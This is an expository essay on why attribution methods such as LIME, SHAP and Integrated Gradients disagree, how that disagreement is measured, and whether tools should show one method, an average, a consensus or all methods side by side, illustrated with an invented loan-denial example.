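# How to present disagreement between attribution methods to people who must act on them

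## What attribution methods report and how their disagreement is measured

An attribution method gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a signed score for its contribution to one prediction. If a model recommends rejecting a loan application, missed payments might get a large positive score, the size of the loan a small positive one, and income a negative one, meaning that income counted in the applicant's favour. Data scientists use such scores to debug models and to explain them to clients and managers, and lenders use the scores to give applicants a reason for a decision. Dozens of methods exist, and they often give different scores for the same prediction. Whoever builds the tool that displays the scores then has to decide what to show a loan officer or doctor.

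### What the scores measure

A model f turns an input x, a list of feature values, into a number f(x), such as the probability that a borrower defaults. An attribution for that input assigns a number to each feature. Most methods do this by splitting the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features, where x′ is a reference input called the baseline. The baseline can be a row of zeros, the average applicant or a draw from the training data. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no method is free of choices of this kind.

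Some methods also need a value function, the rule for what the model outputs when some features count as absent. A model with five inputs cannot run on three, so the rule has to supply values for the other two. It can take them from the baseline or from other applicants, whether or not they resemble this one. Or it can average the model's output over only the applicants who match this one on the remaining features. The two rules are guaranteed to give the same result only if the features are independent, and features such as income and loan size rarely are.

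LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many random changes to the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the changed inputs closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds features one at a time and scores each feature by how much adding it changes the output, averaged over all possible orders. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, so variants such as KernelSHAP estimate the average from a sample.

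The gradient is the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature, measured at the input being explained. SmoothGrad averages that slope over nearby points, and Gradient times Input multiplies it by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies it by the feature's change between the two, so that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

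Attribution methods can give very different results even for a very simple model. Suppose the output rises by .5 for every unit of a feature, the applicant has 4 units, and the baseline is 6. The gradient is .5, and Gradient times Input gives 2. Integrated Gradients gives .5 × (4 − 6) = −1, and so does SHAP if 6 is the average in its reference data. Each number is correct about the model, although they differ in sign. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) proves that, in models with more structure, interactions between groups of features cause methods such as SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients to disagree.

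None of these scores predicts what would happen if the applicant earned more. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state and which are even more rarely true.

### Different methods or different models

Attribution methods disagree when, for the same model and the same prediction, they differ in the top features, their order or their sign. This is easy to confuse with the different rankings that one method can give for two equally good models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often those rankings differ, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. Among pairs of models that made the same predictions, 35.4% had SHAP rankings with a correlation below .5. In the paper's example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions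 for a model built from decision trees and age for a logistic regression. Rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type and differed between types, such as trees and linear models.

In that situation, SHAP may well describe both models correctly, because the two models work differently. The finding matters a great deal to someone choosing which model to deploy. But a loan officer uses only one model, and when attribution methods conflict, they give her different explanations of that same model.

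Scores can also change when only the random sample differs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares five runs of SHAP on the same model and case, and the top features can differ from run to run. More sampling reduces this variation, but it doesn't resolve disagreement between methods that compute different quantities.

### A loan example

The case in the table is invented. A lender's model recommends denying an application, and five attribution methods each score the same five features. Positive scores count towards denial and negative scores count against it.

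| Feature | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Method 4 | Method 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | .40 | .35 | .45 | .30 | .38 |
| Debt ratio | .25 | .30 | −.20 | .22 | −.15 |
| Income | −.20 | −.15 | −.10 | −.26 | −.12 |
| Account age | .02 | −.02 | .01 | .04 | −.02 |
| Loan size | .10 | .03 | .12 | .02 | .04 |

All five methods rank missed payments first, with a positive sign, and all five give income a negative score. The methods disagree on debt ratio, which has the second-largest score in four of the five columns. Methods 1, 2 and 4 count it as a reason for denial, while methods 3 and 5 count it in the applicant's favour. An officer who had only method 1 would tell the applicant to reduce her debts, but an officer who had only method 3 would have no grounds for that advice.

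Account age also changes sign between methods, but its score never exceeds .04 in magnitude. Whether that counts as disagreement depends on the noise threshold, the magnitude above which a score counts as more than random variation. Loan size has the same sign under every method, but its rank varies between third and last.

### What practitioners count as disagreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) began the study of disagreement as its own subject. The 2024 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* supersedes the preprint and has different counts. The team interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies in technology and financial services, all of whom used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often run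 into disagreement.

When asked what they would call a disagreement, 21 respondents named different sets of top features, and said they usually looked at the first five to ten. Nineteen named a difference in a feature's sign. One of them recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another. Eighteen named a difference in the order of the top features, and 16 named a difference in the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

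Almost nobody cared about the numbers themselves. Twenty-four of the 25 thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns parts of a predicted probability. (The loan example puts all five methods on one scale, which is a simplification.)

The team recruited through the companies' explainable machine-learning groups and mailing lists, so the 84% who had often encountered disagreement came from a group that already compares methods. The share among data scientists at large could be much lower, if only because someone who runs a single method never sees a conflict. In a later online study by the same team, with some of the same participants, 14 of 19 practitioners reported disagreements in their own work, and three of the other five said they had not really paid attention to the issue.

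### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four use only the top k features of each method, which are the k features with the largest scores regardless of sign. The other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how two methods order any set of features the user picks. For all six, lower values mean stronger disagreement. The last column of the table gives their values for methods 1 and 3 of the loan example, with k = 3 for the first four and all five features for the other two.

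| Measure | What it computes | Methods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both lists contain | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists contain in the same position | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both lists contain in the same position and with the same sign | 1/3 |
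| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | .90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | .90 |

The top three features for method 1 are missed payments, debt ratio and income. For method 3 they are missed payments, debt ratio and loan size, because loan size (.12) has a larger absolute value than income (−.10). The lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Missed payments come first and debt ratio second in both lists, so rank agreement is also 2/3. Debt ratio has opposite signs in the two lists, so only missed payments match in sign. Sign agreement is therefore 1/3, and so is the measure that requires both position and sign to match.

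By the measures in the last two rows, methods 1 and 3 are nearly identical, although they contradict each other on whether debt was a reason for the denial. When all five features are ordered by size of score, ignoring sign, the only difference between the methods is that income and loan size trade places. Spearman's formula therefore gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = .90, and nine of the ten pairs of features are in the same order. Ordering the features by signed score instead, from most positive to most negative, lowers the rank correlation to .40, so readers should check which ordering a reported rank correlation uses.

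Methods 1 and 4 differ in the opposite way. They have the same top three features with the same signs, so feature agreement and sign agreement are both 1. But debt ratio and income swap second and third place, so rank agreement is only 1/3, which seems harsh for such a small difference. In an appendix, Krishna and colleagues also try weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit when a feature's ranks are close. For methods 1 and 4 it is 7/9.

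When a model has few features, some agreement is expected by chance. Two lists of three features drawn at random from five share, on average, three-fifths of their members, so the feature agreement of 2/3 between methods 1 and 3 is hardly better than chance. None of the six measures tests faithfulness, which is how well an attribution matches what the model computes rather than what looks plausible to a person, so two methods can agree perfectly and both be wrong about the model.

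### How much the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient times Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For the methods that rely on sampling, they used enough samples that adding more barely changed the scores, so noise between runs should explain little of what they found. They treated disagreement as nontrivial when a measure fell below .75, or below .50 for rank correlation.

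Their main tabular dataset was COMPAS, which has seven features on 4,937 criminal defendants whom a commercial tool had scored for risk of reoffending. With a neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Feature agreement looked better, but the team compared the top five of seven features, where random lists would score .71 on average.

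The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. This is roughly what one would expect from their arithmetic, since the gradient and SmoothGrad report slopes, while the other two multiply a slope by an amount.

Results on German Credit, which has 20 features for 1,000 loan applicants, were similar or somewhat worse. However, the number of features does not seem to be the main cause. The team saw no drastic change overall on two further datasets, the larger of which has 128 features, though LIME and KernelSHAP disagreed more with the other methods on that one.

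The methods disagreed most on text. The model sorted news sentences into four topics, using each word as a feature. The team compared the top 11 words from each method, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below .1 for most pairs of methods. The average rank correlation with the other methods was .27 for LIME and .11 for KernelSHAP.

The strongest and weakest agreement both occurred on images. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of .90 and a signed rank agreement of .82 when the features were whole regions of a picture. For Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which were compared on single pixels, the correlation was .001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how finely the image is divided into features, but the methods also differ between the two comparisons, so the results cannot show which factor is responsible.

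A later measurement gives their suggestion some support. *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* compares LIME and SHAP pixel by pixel on 200 small pictures of clothing and finds an average rank correlation of only .22. Which pair of methods agrees best depends on the measure. In the same data, Integrated Gradients correlated better with LIME (.63) than with SHAP (.37), but shared more of its top tenth of pixels with SHAP (34%) than with LIME (28%). Chance would give an overlap of about 10%.

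*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared SHAP with LIME on a credit model built from 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. Owning a home ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. Kendall's rank correlation on the eight shared features was .43, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few features.

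These rankings are averages over 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME, so they do not show how often the methods disagree about an individual applicant. Such disagreements may partly cancel out in an average or not appear in it at all.

The same system's five component models agreed well under SHAP, with a Kendall correlation of .78. Four of the five are tree ensembles, so this fits Thackshanaramana's finding that models of one type tend to agree. A lender who checked the explanation only by swapping one tree model for another would have found it stable and missed the larger disagreement between attribution methods.

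It is less clear why attribution methods disagree more on some models than on others. Krishna and colleagues found at least as much disagreement for neural networks as for logistic regression, and thought that model complexity might be responsible. Two medical and biosignal studies instead found more disagreement for simpler models. In *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, which classifies eye movements from electrical signals, the rank correlation between SHAP and LIME was .83 for a random forest and .24 for a much simpler single decision tree. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, logistic regression had the lowest overlap, an average of 2.5 of the top five features, compared with 4 for the random forest. Both studies compared SHAP's overall ranking with LIME's scores for selected cases, so part of each gap may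 only reflect the difference between a typical case and a particular one. They are therefore weak evidence against the complexity explanation, but they are enough to doubt that using a simple model avoids disagreement.

### Four possible displays

Practitioners have no settled way to handle these conflicts. Of the 14 in the online study who had encountered disagreement at work, 12 either relied on personal rules of thumb or had no clear way to resolve it. A tool that presents attributions can decide for them how to handle disagreement, in four main ways.

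The screen can show one chosen method. With method 1, the officer in the loan example sees debt ratio as the second reason for denial and can't tell from the screen that another method would have reversed that attribution.

The display can show an ensemble attribution, a single set of scores made by combining the scores from several methods, usually by averaging. The officer still sees one number per feature. For debt ratio, the positive and negative scores largely cancel, leaving a small positive score that none of the five methods produced.

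A consensus display shows what the methods agree on and marks the rest as unresolved. A loan officer would see that missed payments counted towards denial and income counted against it, but that the methods disagree about which way debt ratio counted.

A side-by-side display shows each method's output separately. The officer sees all five columns of the table, including the conflict over debt ratio, and must work out for herself what to tell the applicant.

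## The case for choosing one method that fits the question

On one view, whoever builds the tool should work out what the user wants to know, pick the attribution method that measures it, and show only that method's scores, so the tool needs no special display for disagreement. Attribution methods give different scores because they compute different quantities, and usually the user wants to know only one of them. A loan officer has neither the time nor the training to choose between LIME and SHAP, but the builder can choose once for all applicants.

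Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution. The path is the route from baseline to input along which Integrated Gradients averages slopes, and the perturbation distribution is the rule by which methods such as LIME generate changed inputs. When the methods differ in these choices, a difference in scores reflects the choices and not the model.

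### Two disagreements without an error

Suppose a model has two features, x₁ and x₂, and its output is f = x₁. In the data, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, but the model doesn't use it. Both features equal 1 for this applicant and average 0 across all applicants. SHAP needs an output for every subset of the features, and two common value functions give different outputs.

| Features present | Interventional value function | Conditional value function |
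|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional value function fills in absent features with values from all applicants, while the conditional one uses only applicants who match on the present features. The two differ when only x₂ is present. The interventional function then averages x₁ over all applicants, which gives 0, while the conditional function uses x₁ = 1 because every applicant with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1.

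With two features, SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two possible orders. With the interventional function, x₁ adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing in either order, so the scores are (1, 0). With the conditional function, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are (.5, .5).

A developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses needs the interventional scores, (1, 0). An auditor who wants to know which facts about an applicant predict the decision, whether or not the model uses them, needs the conditional scores, (.5, .5). If x₂ were a protected characteristic, the two sets of scores would correctly show that the model does not use x₂ and that x₂ still predicts its decisions.

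Each value function has a drawback. The interventional one runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0. That is harmless here, but a real model's output for impossible applicants can be almost anything. The conditional one requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, which is hard to get when there are many. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using the interventional version by default and also discussing the conditional one when the correlation is structural, such as when two columns are functionally related.

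The other example has one feature and the output f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), a curve that rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. At x = 1 the curve is almost flat, so the gradient is only 5e^(−5) ≈ .034. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the whole difference, f(1) − f(0) = 1 − e^(−5) ≈ .993.

If x stood for missed payments on some scale, cutting it from 1 to .9 would lower the output by only about .004, so a small improvement would barely help the applicant. Cutting it to 0 would remove nearly all of the output. The gradient describes the effect of the small change, and Integrated Gradients describes the effect of the large one. The choice of method can also reverse the ranking of features. If the model had another feature z that added .2z to the output, with z = 1 and a baseline of 0, the gradient would rank z above x (.2 against .034), but Integrated Gradients would rank it below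 x (.2 against .993).

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer some evidence that such differences explain much of the disagreement in practice. They prove that eight common methods fit a linear model to the original model, and differ only in the neighbourhood of inputs they use and how they measure the fit's error. They applied seven of the methods to a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features. The gradient and SmoothGrad returned the regression's weights. LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient times Input and occlusion (which blanks out one feature at a time) returned the weights multiplied by the feature values.

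The methods fell into the same two groups on a neural network, and Krishna and colleagues had found a similar split. A linear regression is simple to explain, so when methods disagree about one, the model can hardly be the cause.

### Baselines, replacement values and sampling

The choice of baseline alone can reverse a score's sign. Suppose the applicant in the loan example has a debt ratio of 35%, and the model's output rises with debt. If approved applicants average 30%, a method that uses them as its baseline counts her debt towards the denial, because her ratio is higher than theirs. If all applicants average 40%, a method that uses that average as its baseline counts her debt in her favour, because her ratio is lower. This difference in baselines could be enough to explain the conflict over debt ratio.

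Baselines also affect how methods divide an interaction between features. For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (.5, .5) with a baseline of (0, 0), but (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0), because then only x₂ has changed. Any feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero. An applicant with exactly average income would have an income score of zero under an average baseline, however strongly the model responds to income. Sarpong and Commey argue that this dependence on the baseline is a fault only if a researcher leaves the baseline unstated or presents the result as canonical.

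Methods that change the input need a replacement for whatever they remove, and the choice of replacement matters as much as the choice of baseline. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) trained a network to mark flooded areas in satellite radar images. They scored each patch of an image by replacing it and recording how the network's confidence in water changed in the rest of the flooded area. They compared five replacements: the lowest value in the image channel, the average land value, a random value typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the same pixels in shuffled order.

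When patches were replaced with the lowest value, land generally scored higher than water, although the paper's tests suggest that the network relies mainly on water. This is probably because water looks dark on radar, so darkening a patch of land is like adding a pond. In scenes with wide rivers, replacing patches with average land gave water positive scores and land negative ones, while shuffling the pixels reversed both signs. A narrow river channel could also score differently in a large square that included its banks than in a patch that followed its outline.

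The pond is a bad choice, and a builder who knows radar would avoid it. The conflict between average land and shuffled pixels is harder to dismiss. Replacing water with land tests whether the network's output depends on the water being there, while shuffling tests whether it depends on the order of the pixels. Someone who asks which parts of the image mattered could mean either.

Sampling error is different, because more computing reduces it. Halving SHAP's typical error takes about four times as many randomly drawn orders of the features. Integrated Gradients also has a numerical error, because software approximates the continuous path with a finite number of steps. For the curve 1 − e^(−5x), a single step that uses the slope at the end of the path gives .034, the same as the gradient. Five such steps give .58 and fifty give .94; the exact answer is .993. Better numerical rules converge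 faster, but a user who compared a crude run with an exact one would see a large disagreement caused only by the approximation.

### A test for real disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for deciding whether two methods really disagree:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
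4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on all of the above.

In the loan example, methods 1 and 3 give debt ratio scores of .25 and −.20. The builder first checks that both methods explain the probability of default, rather than one explaining its logarithm, and that neither has merged debt ratio with loan size. She then compares their baselines. If method 1 uses approved applicants and method 3 uses all applicants, the scores reflect different comparisons, and she only has to decide which one the officer needs. If the baselines match, she reruns both methods with more samples to see whether the signs hold.

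Some differences remain even when the output, features and baseline match and both calculations are exact. For f = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley value is (1/2, 1/2), because neither feature has any effect without the other. Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3), because along the path the output is steeper in x₁ than in x₂. The protocol would classify this as a substantive disagreement, but under Sarpong and Commey's own principle it would be due to the path, which the protocol leaves out. If the protocol did include the path and every other choice, two methods that passed it would be nearly the same method, so little disagreement could remain.

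That makes the principle hard to refute, but also a little less impressive than it looks. It explains where a disagreement comes from without showing that the user has any reason to prefer one side. Sarpong and Commey also don't count how many conflicts in published studies would remain under their protocol, so the claim that most disagreement is harmless rests on examples and on groupings like those Han and colleagues found.

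Sarpong and Commey also offer a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. Three items define the question: the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature and how the display transforms the scores, and the baseline. Four describe the method: its value function or perturbation distribution, its path or sampling design, the mathematical properties it satisfies, and its approximation error and random seeds. The remaining three concern evidence: a check that randomising the model's weights or training labels changes the scores, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known ways the method can fail in this setting.

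Their example is a credit model with 14 features, which they explain using an exact version of SHAP for tree models and 1,000 reference applicants. The example ends with a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated at .71, so the interventional scores understate their joint effect.

A checklist like this records an analyst's choices but doesn't help make them, since the analyst could complete it just as well for the conditional value function and get different scores. Most of it belongs in the documentation, because a loan officer has no use for random seeds. But the officer does need to know the baseline, because a score for debt ratio has no clear meaning without knowing whether the comparison is with approved applicants or with everyone. A tool that shows a single method can display the baseline in half a line.

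### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a well-known theorem about what a user can infer from attribution scores about how the model would respond to a change. Sarpong and Commey describe it instead as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties at once, which would make disagreement unavoidable.

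The theorem concerns a user who has only the attribution scores for one applicant and wants to know which of two ways the model's output behaves as one feature moves within a range around its current value, for example whether it rises or falls. It covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

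There are two assumptions. The baseline must put some weight outside the range, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave in either way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Then, for any rule that guesses the behaviour from the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity here is the probability that the user guesses correctly when the output behaves in one of the two ways, and sensitivity is the probability that they guess correctly when it behaves in the other. Each is calculated for the model in the class that makes it lowest. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, which the user could also achieve by tossing a coin.

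The curve from earlier shows why. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0) = .993, whatever happens in between. Another model could climb from the same f(0) to 1.2 at x = .8, then fall steadily, passing through .993 at x = 1. It would get the same score, even though raising x at that point lowers the output. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both.

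The theorem doesn't address whether methods disagree with each other, and the scores still divide up f(x) − f(x′). It is a worst-case result, so a user who knows more about the model may do better than chance. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for differentiable models, the gradient can perfectly distinguish outputs that are sensitive to a feature from outputs that are not, provided the changes in the feature are small enough.

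Their experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They then tested whether a feature's score could be used to tell if raising the feature, within about 10% of its range, would raise or lower the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably, and on images no method did much better than chance.

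Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then, where possible, running the model on changed inputs. Their worst-case guarantee for testing whether a model responds to any of ten features requires roughly 20,000 evaluations for perfect specificity and a sensitivity above 90%. But if the loan officer only wants to know whether a debt ratio of 30% would have changed the decision, one evaluation is enough. That test holds all other features fixed, and its result is about the model rather than the applicant's finances, but it settles whether methods 1 or 3 would have led to the right advice.

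So I think the theorem supports fitting the method to the question, but counts against the method many tools would use.

SHAP suits an officer who wants to know what set this applicant apart from approved ones, because completeness guarantees that the scores account for the whole gap in the model's output. But the scores are a poor guide to what the applicant should change, and showing them alone encourages the officer to use them that way.

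Han and colleagues prove a different limit. If an explanation fits the model closely in one neighbourhood of inputs, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. Here d is the largest error that the best available simple model makes over all inputs. If the original model is linear, d is 0 and the theorem sets no limit. The less linear the model is, the larger d becomes.

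This is weaker than it may sound, because the neighbourhood where the explanation fails could be far from any input the user cares about. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies a neighbourhood, and that the best explanation then follows from that choice. This is close to a mathematical version of the one-method view.

Their advice on choosing is less convincing. They favour methods that recover a linear model's weights exactly. For continuous features, these include the gradient, SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, but not Integrated Gradients or KernelSHAP in their usual form. But a weight is the right answer only to a question about slopes. An officer who asks why this applicant was denied also needs to know how far the applicant is from the baseline, which the weight doesn't show.

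*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. The proof relies on equally accurate models that rank such features differently. The result therefore matters to a lender who retrains the model and expects the same explanations afterwards, but it does not rule out choosing a method for one fixed model.

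### Choosing by faithfulness

A builder who can't choose a method by argument will also find it hard to choose one to display by testing several for faithfulness, because nobody knows the true attributions for a real model. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that the available metrics therefore allow only a rough comparison of methods, and that in most cases none of them unambiguously shows how good a method is in absolute terms.

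The metrics used to compare explanations can also contradict each other. Sufficiency measures how far the model's output falls when only the top features are kept, so a small fall is better. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are removed, so a large fall is better. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to its output if either of two records shows missed payments, and 0.4 if the debt ratio is high. An applicant with missed payments on both records and a high debt ratio gets an output of 1. One explanation names the first record as the top feature, and another names the debt ratio. The first explanation does better on sufficiency, because keeping only the first record lowers the output by 0.4, while keeping only the debt ratio lowers it by 0.6. It does worse on comprehensiveness, because removing the first record doesn't change the output, while removing the debt ratio lowers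 it by 0.4.

| Top feature | Fall when only it remains (lower is better) | Fall when it is removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First record of missed payments | .4 | 0 |
| Debt ratio | .6 | .4 |

Sufficiency favours the record and comprehensiveness favours debt ratio, because the second record substitutes for the first when the first is removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines such reversals between sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity is the squared error between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change.

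A single metric can also rank different methods first. Deletion tests remove features in order of their scores and track the output, so they need a replacement value, as the attribution methods do. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this value strongly affects how methods rank on deletion tests and on the reverse test, which inserts features one by one. Han and colleagues found the same sensitivity with their life-expectancy network. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input performed best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad performed best.

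In the flood study, Schlegel and Hänsch first deleted regions by adding noise, but the network classified the noisy regions as water, whatever they had shown before. They then replaced water with average land and land with average water. No replacement scheme was the most faithful in general. Shuffling pixels did well in scenes with small, scattered patches of water, but perhaps for the wrong reason, since shuffling destroys a patch's shoreline and the network may have reacted to that loss.

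An attribution method can also reflect how much a feature matters without reflecting the direction of its effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested scores for 116 features inside a model, rather than its inputs, by intervening on each feature. For a linear classifier, the scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of .26 with how much each feature mattered, but −.05 with the direction of its effect, which is indistinguishable from zero. A builder who tested only importance would have passed both methods. Whether the result carries over to input features is unclear, but a loan officer needs to know above all whether an applicant's debt ratio counted for or against them.

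The measures are still useful despite these conflicts. For a given distribution of changes to the input, one set of scores minimises infidelity, so a builder who can say which changes matter to the user can use infidelity to choose a method. The builder still has to decide which question the scores should answer, since the measure only applies that decision. Tests can also rule out methods. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a method for images, fails the test in which researchers randomise the model's weights. Its scores barely change, so they cannot be describing what the model learned.

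### When the question leaves several answers open

Choosing one method works only if the user's question determines a single specification, and often it doesn't. An officer who asks why the model denied this applicant has not chosen between approved applicants and all applicants as the baseline, or between the interventional and conditional value functions. She could probably choose a baseline if someone asked her in plain words, and she might be able to choose a value function with the help of an example. But the builder could not infer from any question she is likely to ask whether to split the credit for an interaction equally or two-thirds to one-third.

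A small study suggests that even specialists struggle to match summaries to tasks. In *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues showed seven machine-learning developers four overall rankings of a model's features, all made from the same SHAP scores. Each ranked features by the average size of their scores, the full range of those scores, the range without outliers, or how often a feature was among the top three for an individual.

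Ranking features by average attribution size can give considerably different results from counting how often each is among the most important for an individual. In a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, capital gains ranked third by average size but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked had a much lower average but were in the top three for 34%.

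The developers were asked to describe what the model had learned, explain it to a non-specialist, and plan the next steps in debugging. They did not generally agree on which ranking suited which task, and mostly followed Okeson and colleagues' short notes on possible uses. The study had few participants and broad tasks, and it compared summaries of one method rather than rival methods. For a narrower question, such as which features have extreme effects on a few people, the full range would have been the clear choice.

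Choosing one method probably works when the question is narrow, such as one about a specific change to the debt ratio, but the choice becomes arbitrary as the question gets broader. Sarpong and Commey, who make the strongest case that disagreement reflects choices, also describe an emerging preference in biomedicine and other high-stakes fields for reporting several methods in parallel.

A builder can check whether the open choices matter by listing the specifications that fit the officer's question and computing the scores under each. If debt ratio counts towards the denial under all of them, showing one set of scores is harmless. If the sign of its score changes, the officer's question is not specific enough to determine the answer, and a single column would present the builder's preference, or that of a provider with an interest in the answer, as a fact about the model.

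## The case for averaging the methods

A builder who cannot justify one method over the others can average several, so that no single method's quirks decide the scores. Machine-learning engineers often average several models' predictions because the models' errors partly cancel, and climate scientists do so for much the same reason. The case for an ensemble attribution is that attribution methods' errors also partly cancel.

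### Why an average beats the typical method

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, put this argument into algebra. They suppose that every feature has a true score t, and treat each method's score as an estimate of it. If the methods give scores a₁, …, aₙ with average ā, then

(ā − t)² = mean of (aᵢ − t)² − mean of (aᵢ − ā)².

The squared error of the average equals the methods' mean squared error minus their variance around the average. Each method's error is the sum of its deviation from the average and the average's own error, aᵢ − t = (aᵢ − ā) + (ā − t). Squaring both sides and taking the mean over all methods gives the result, because the deviations add up to zero and the cross term disappears. A variance is never negative, so the squared error of the average never exceeds the methods' mean squared error, and it is smaller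 whenever the methods differ.

Suppose the true score is .2 and three methods give .1, .5 and .6, so that their average is .4.

| | Score | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | .1 | .01 | .09 |
| Method B | .5 | .09 | .01 |
| Method C | .6 | .16 | .04 |
| Mean | .4 | .087 | .047 |

The squared error of the average is (.4 − .2)² = .04, which is also .087 − .047. A method picked at random has an expected squared error of .087, about twice as large, but method A's is only .01. Averaging is therefore guaranteed to do no worse than the expected result of a random pick, but it can do worse than the best method. A builder who would otherwise pick at random gains from averaging, while one with good reason to trust method A does worse by averaging.

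The guarantee also concerns the size of the error, not the sign of the score. If the true score is −.05, and two methods give that score while a third gives .40, the average is .10. Its squared error is .0225, compared with a mean of .0675 across the three methods, but its sign is wrong even though two of the methods had it right. An officer who has to say whether debt counted for or against an applicant would do better with a majority vote.

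### Putting the scores on one scale

Averaging makes sense only if the scores are on the same scale, and most methods' scores are not. When Mahlau and Nolde averaged seven methods for explaining image models without rescaling the scores, PolyCAM dominated the result (*Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, 2022). PolyCAM, which multiplies activations inside the network, can return any positive number. RISE, which hides random parts of an image, returns values between 0 and 1, and SmoothGrad's values are usually tiny.

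Rieger and Hansen divide each heatmap by its total, so that the pixel scores add up to one. This works for their main tests, which keep only positive scores, but it can fail when some scores are negative. In the loan example, method 5's scores add up to only .13, because the positive and negative ones mostly cancel. Dividing by that total would turn its score for missed payments from .38 into 2.92, while method 1's score of .40 would become .70. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of whether explanations are equally good for different groups, instead divides by the sum of the absolute scores before averaging SHAP and LIME. In the loan example, this would make the two scores for missed payments .54 and .41.

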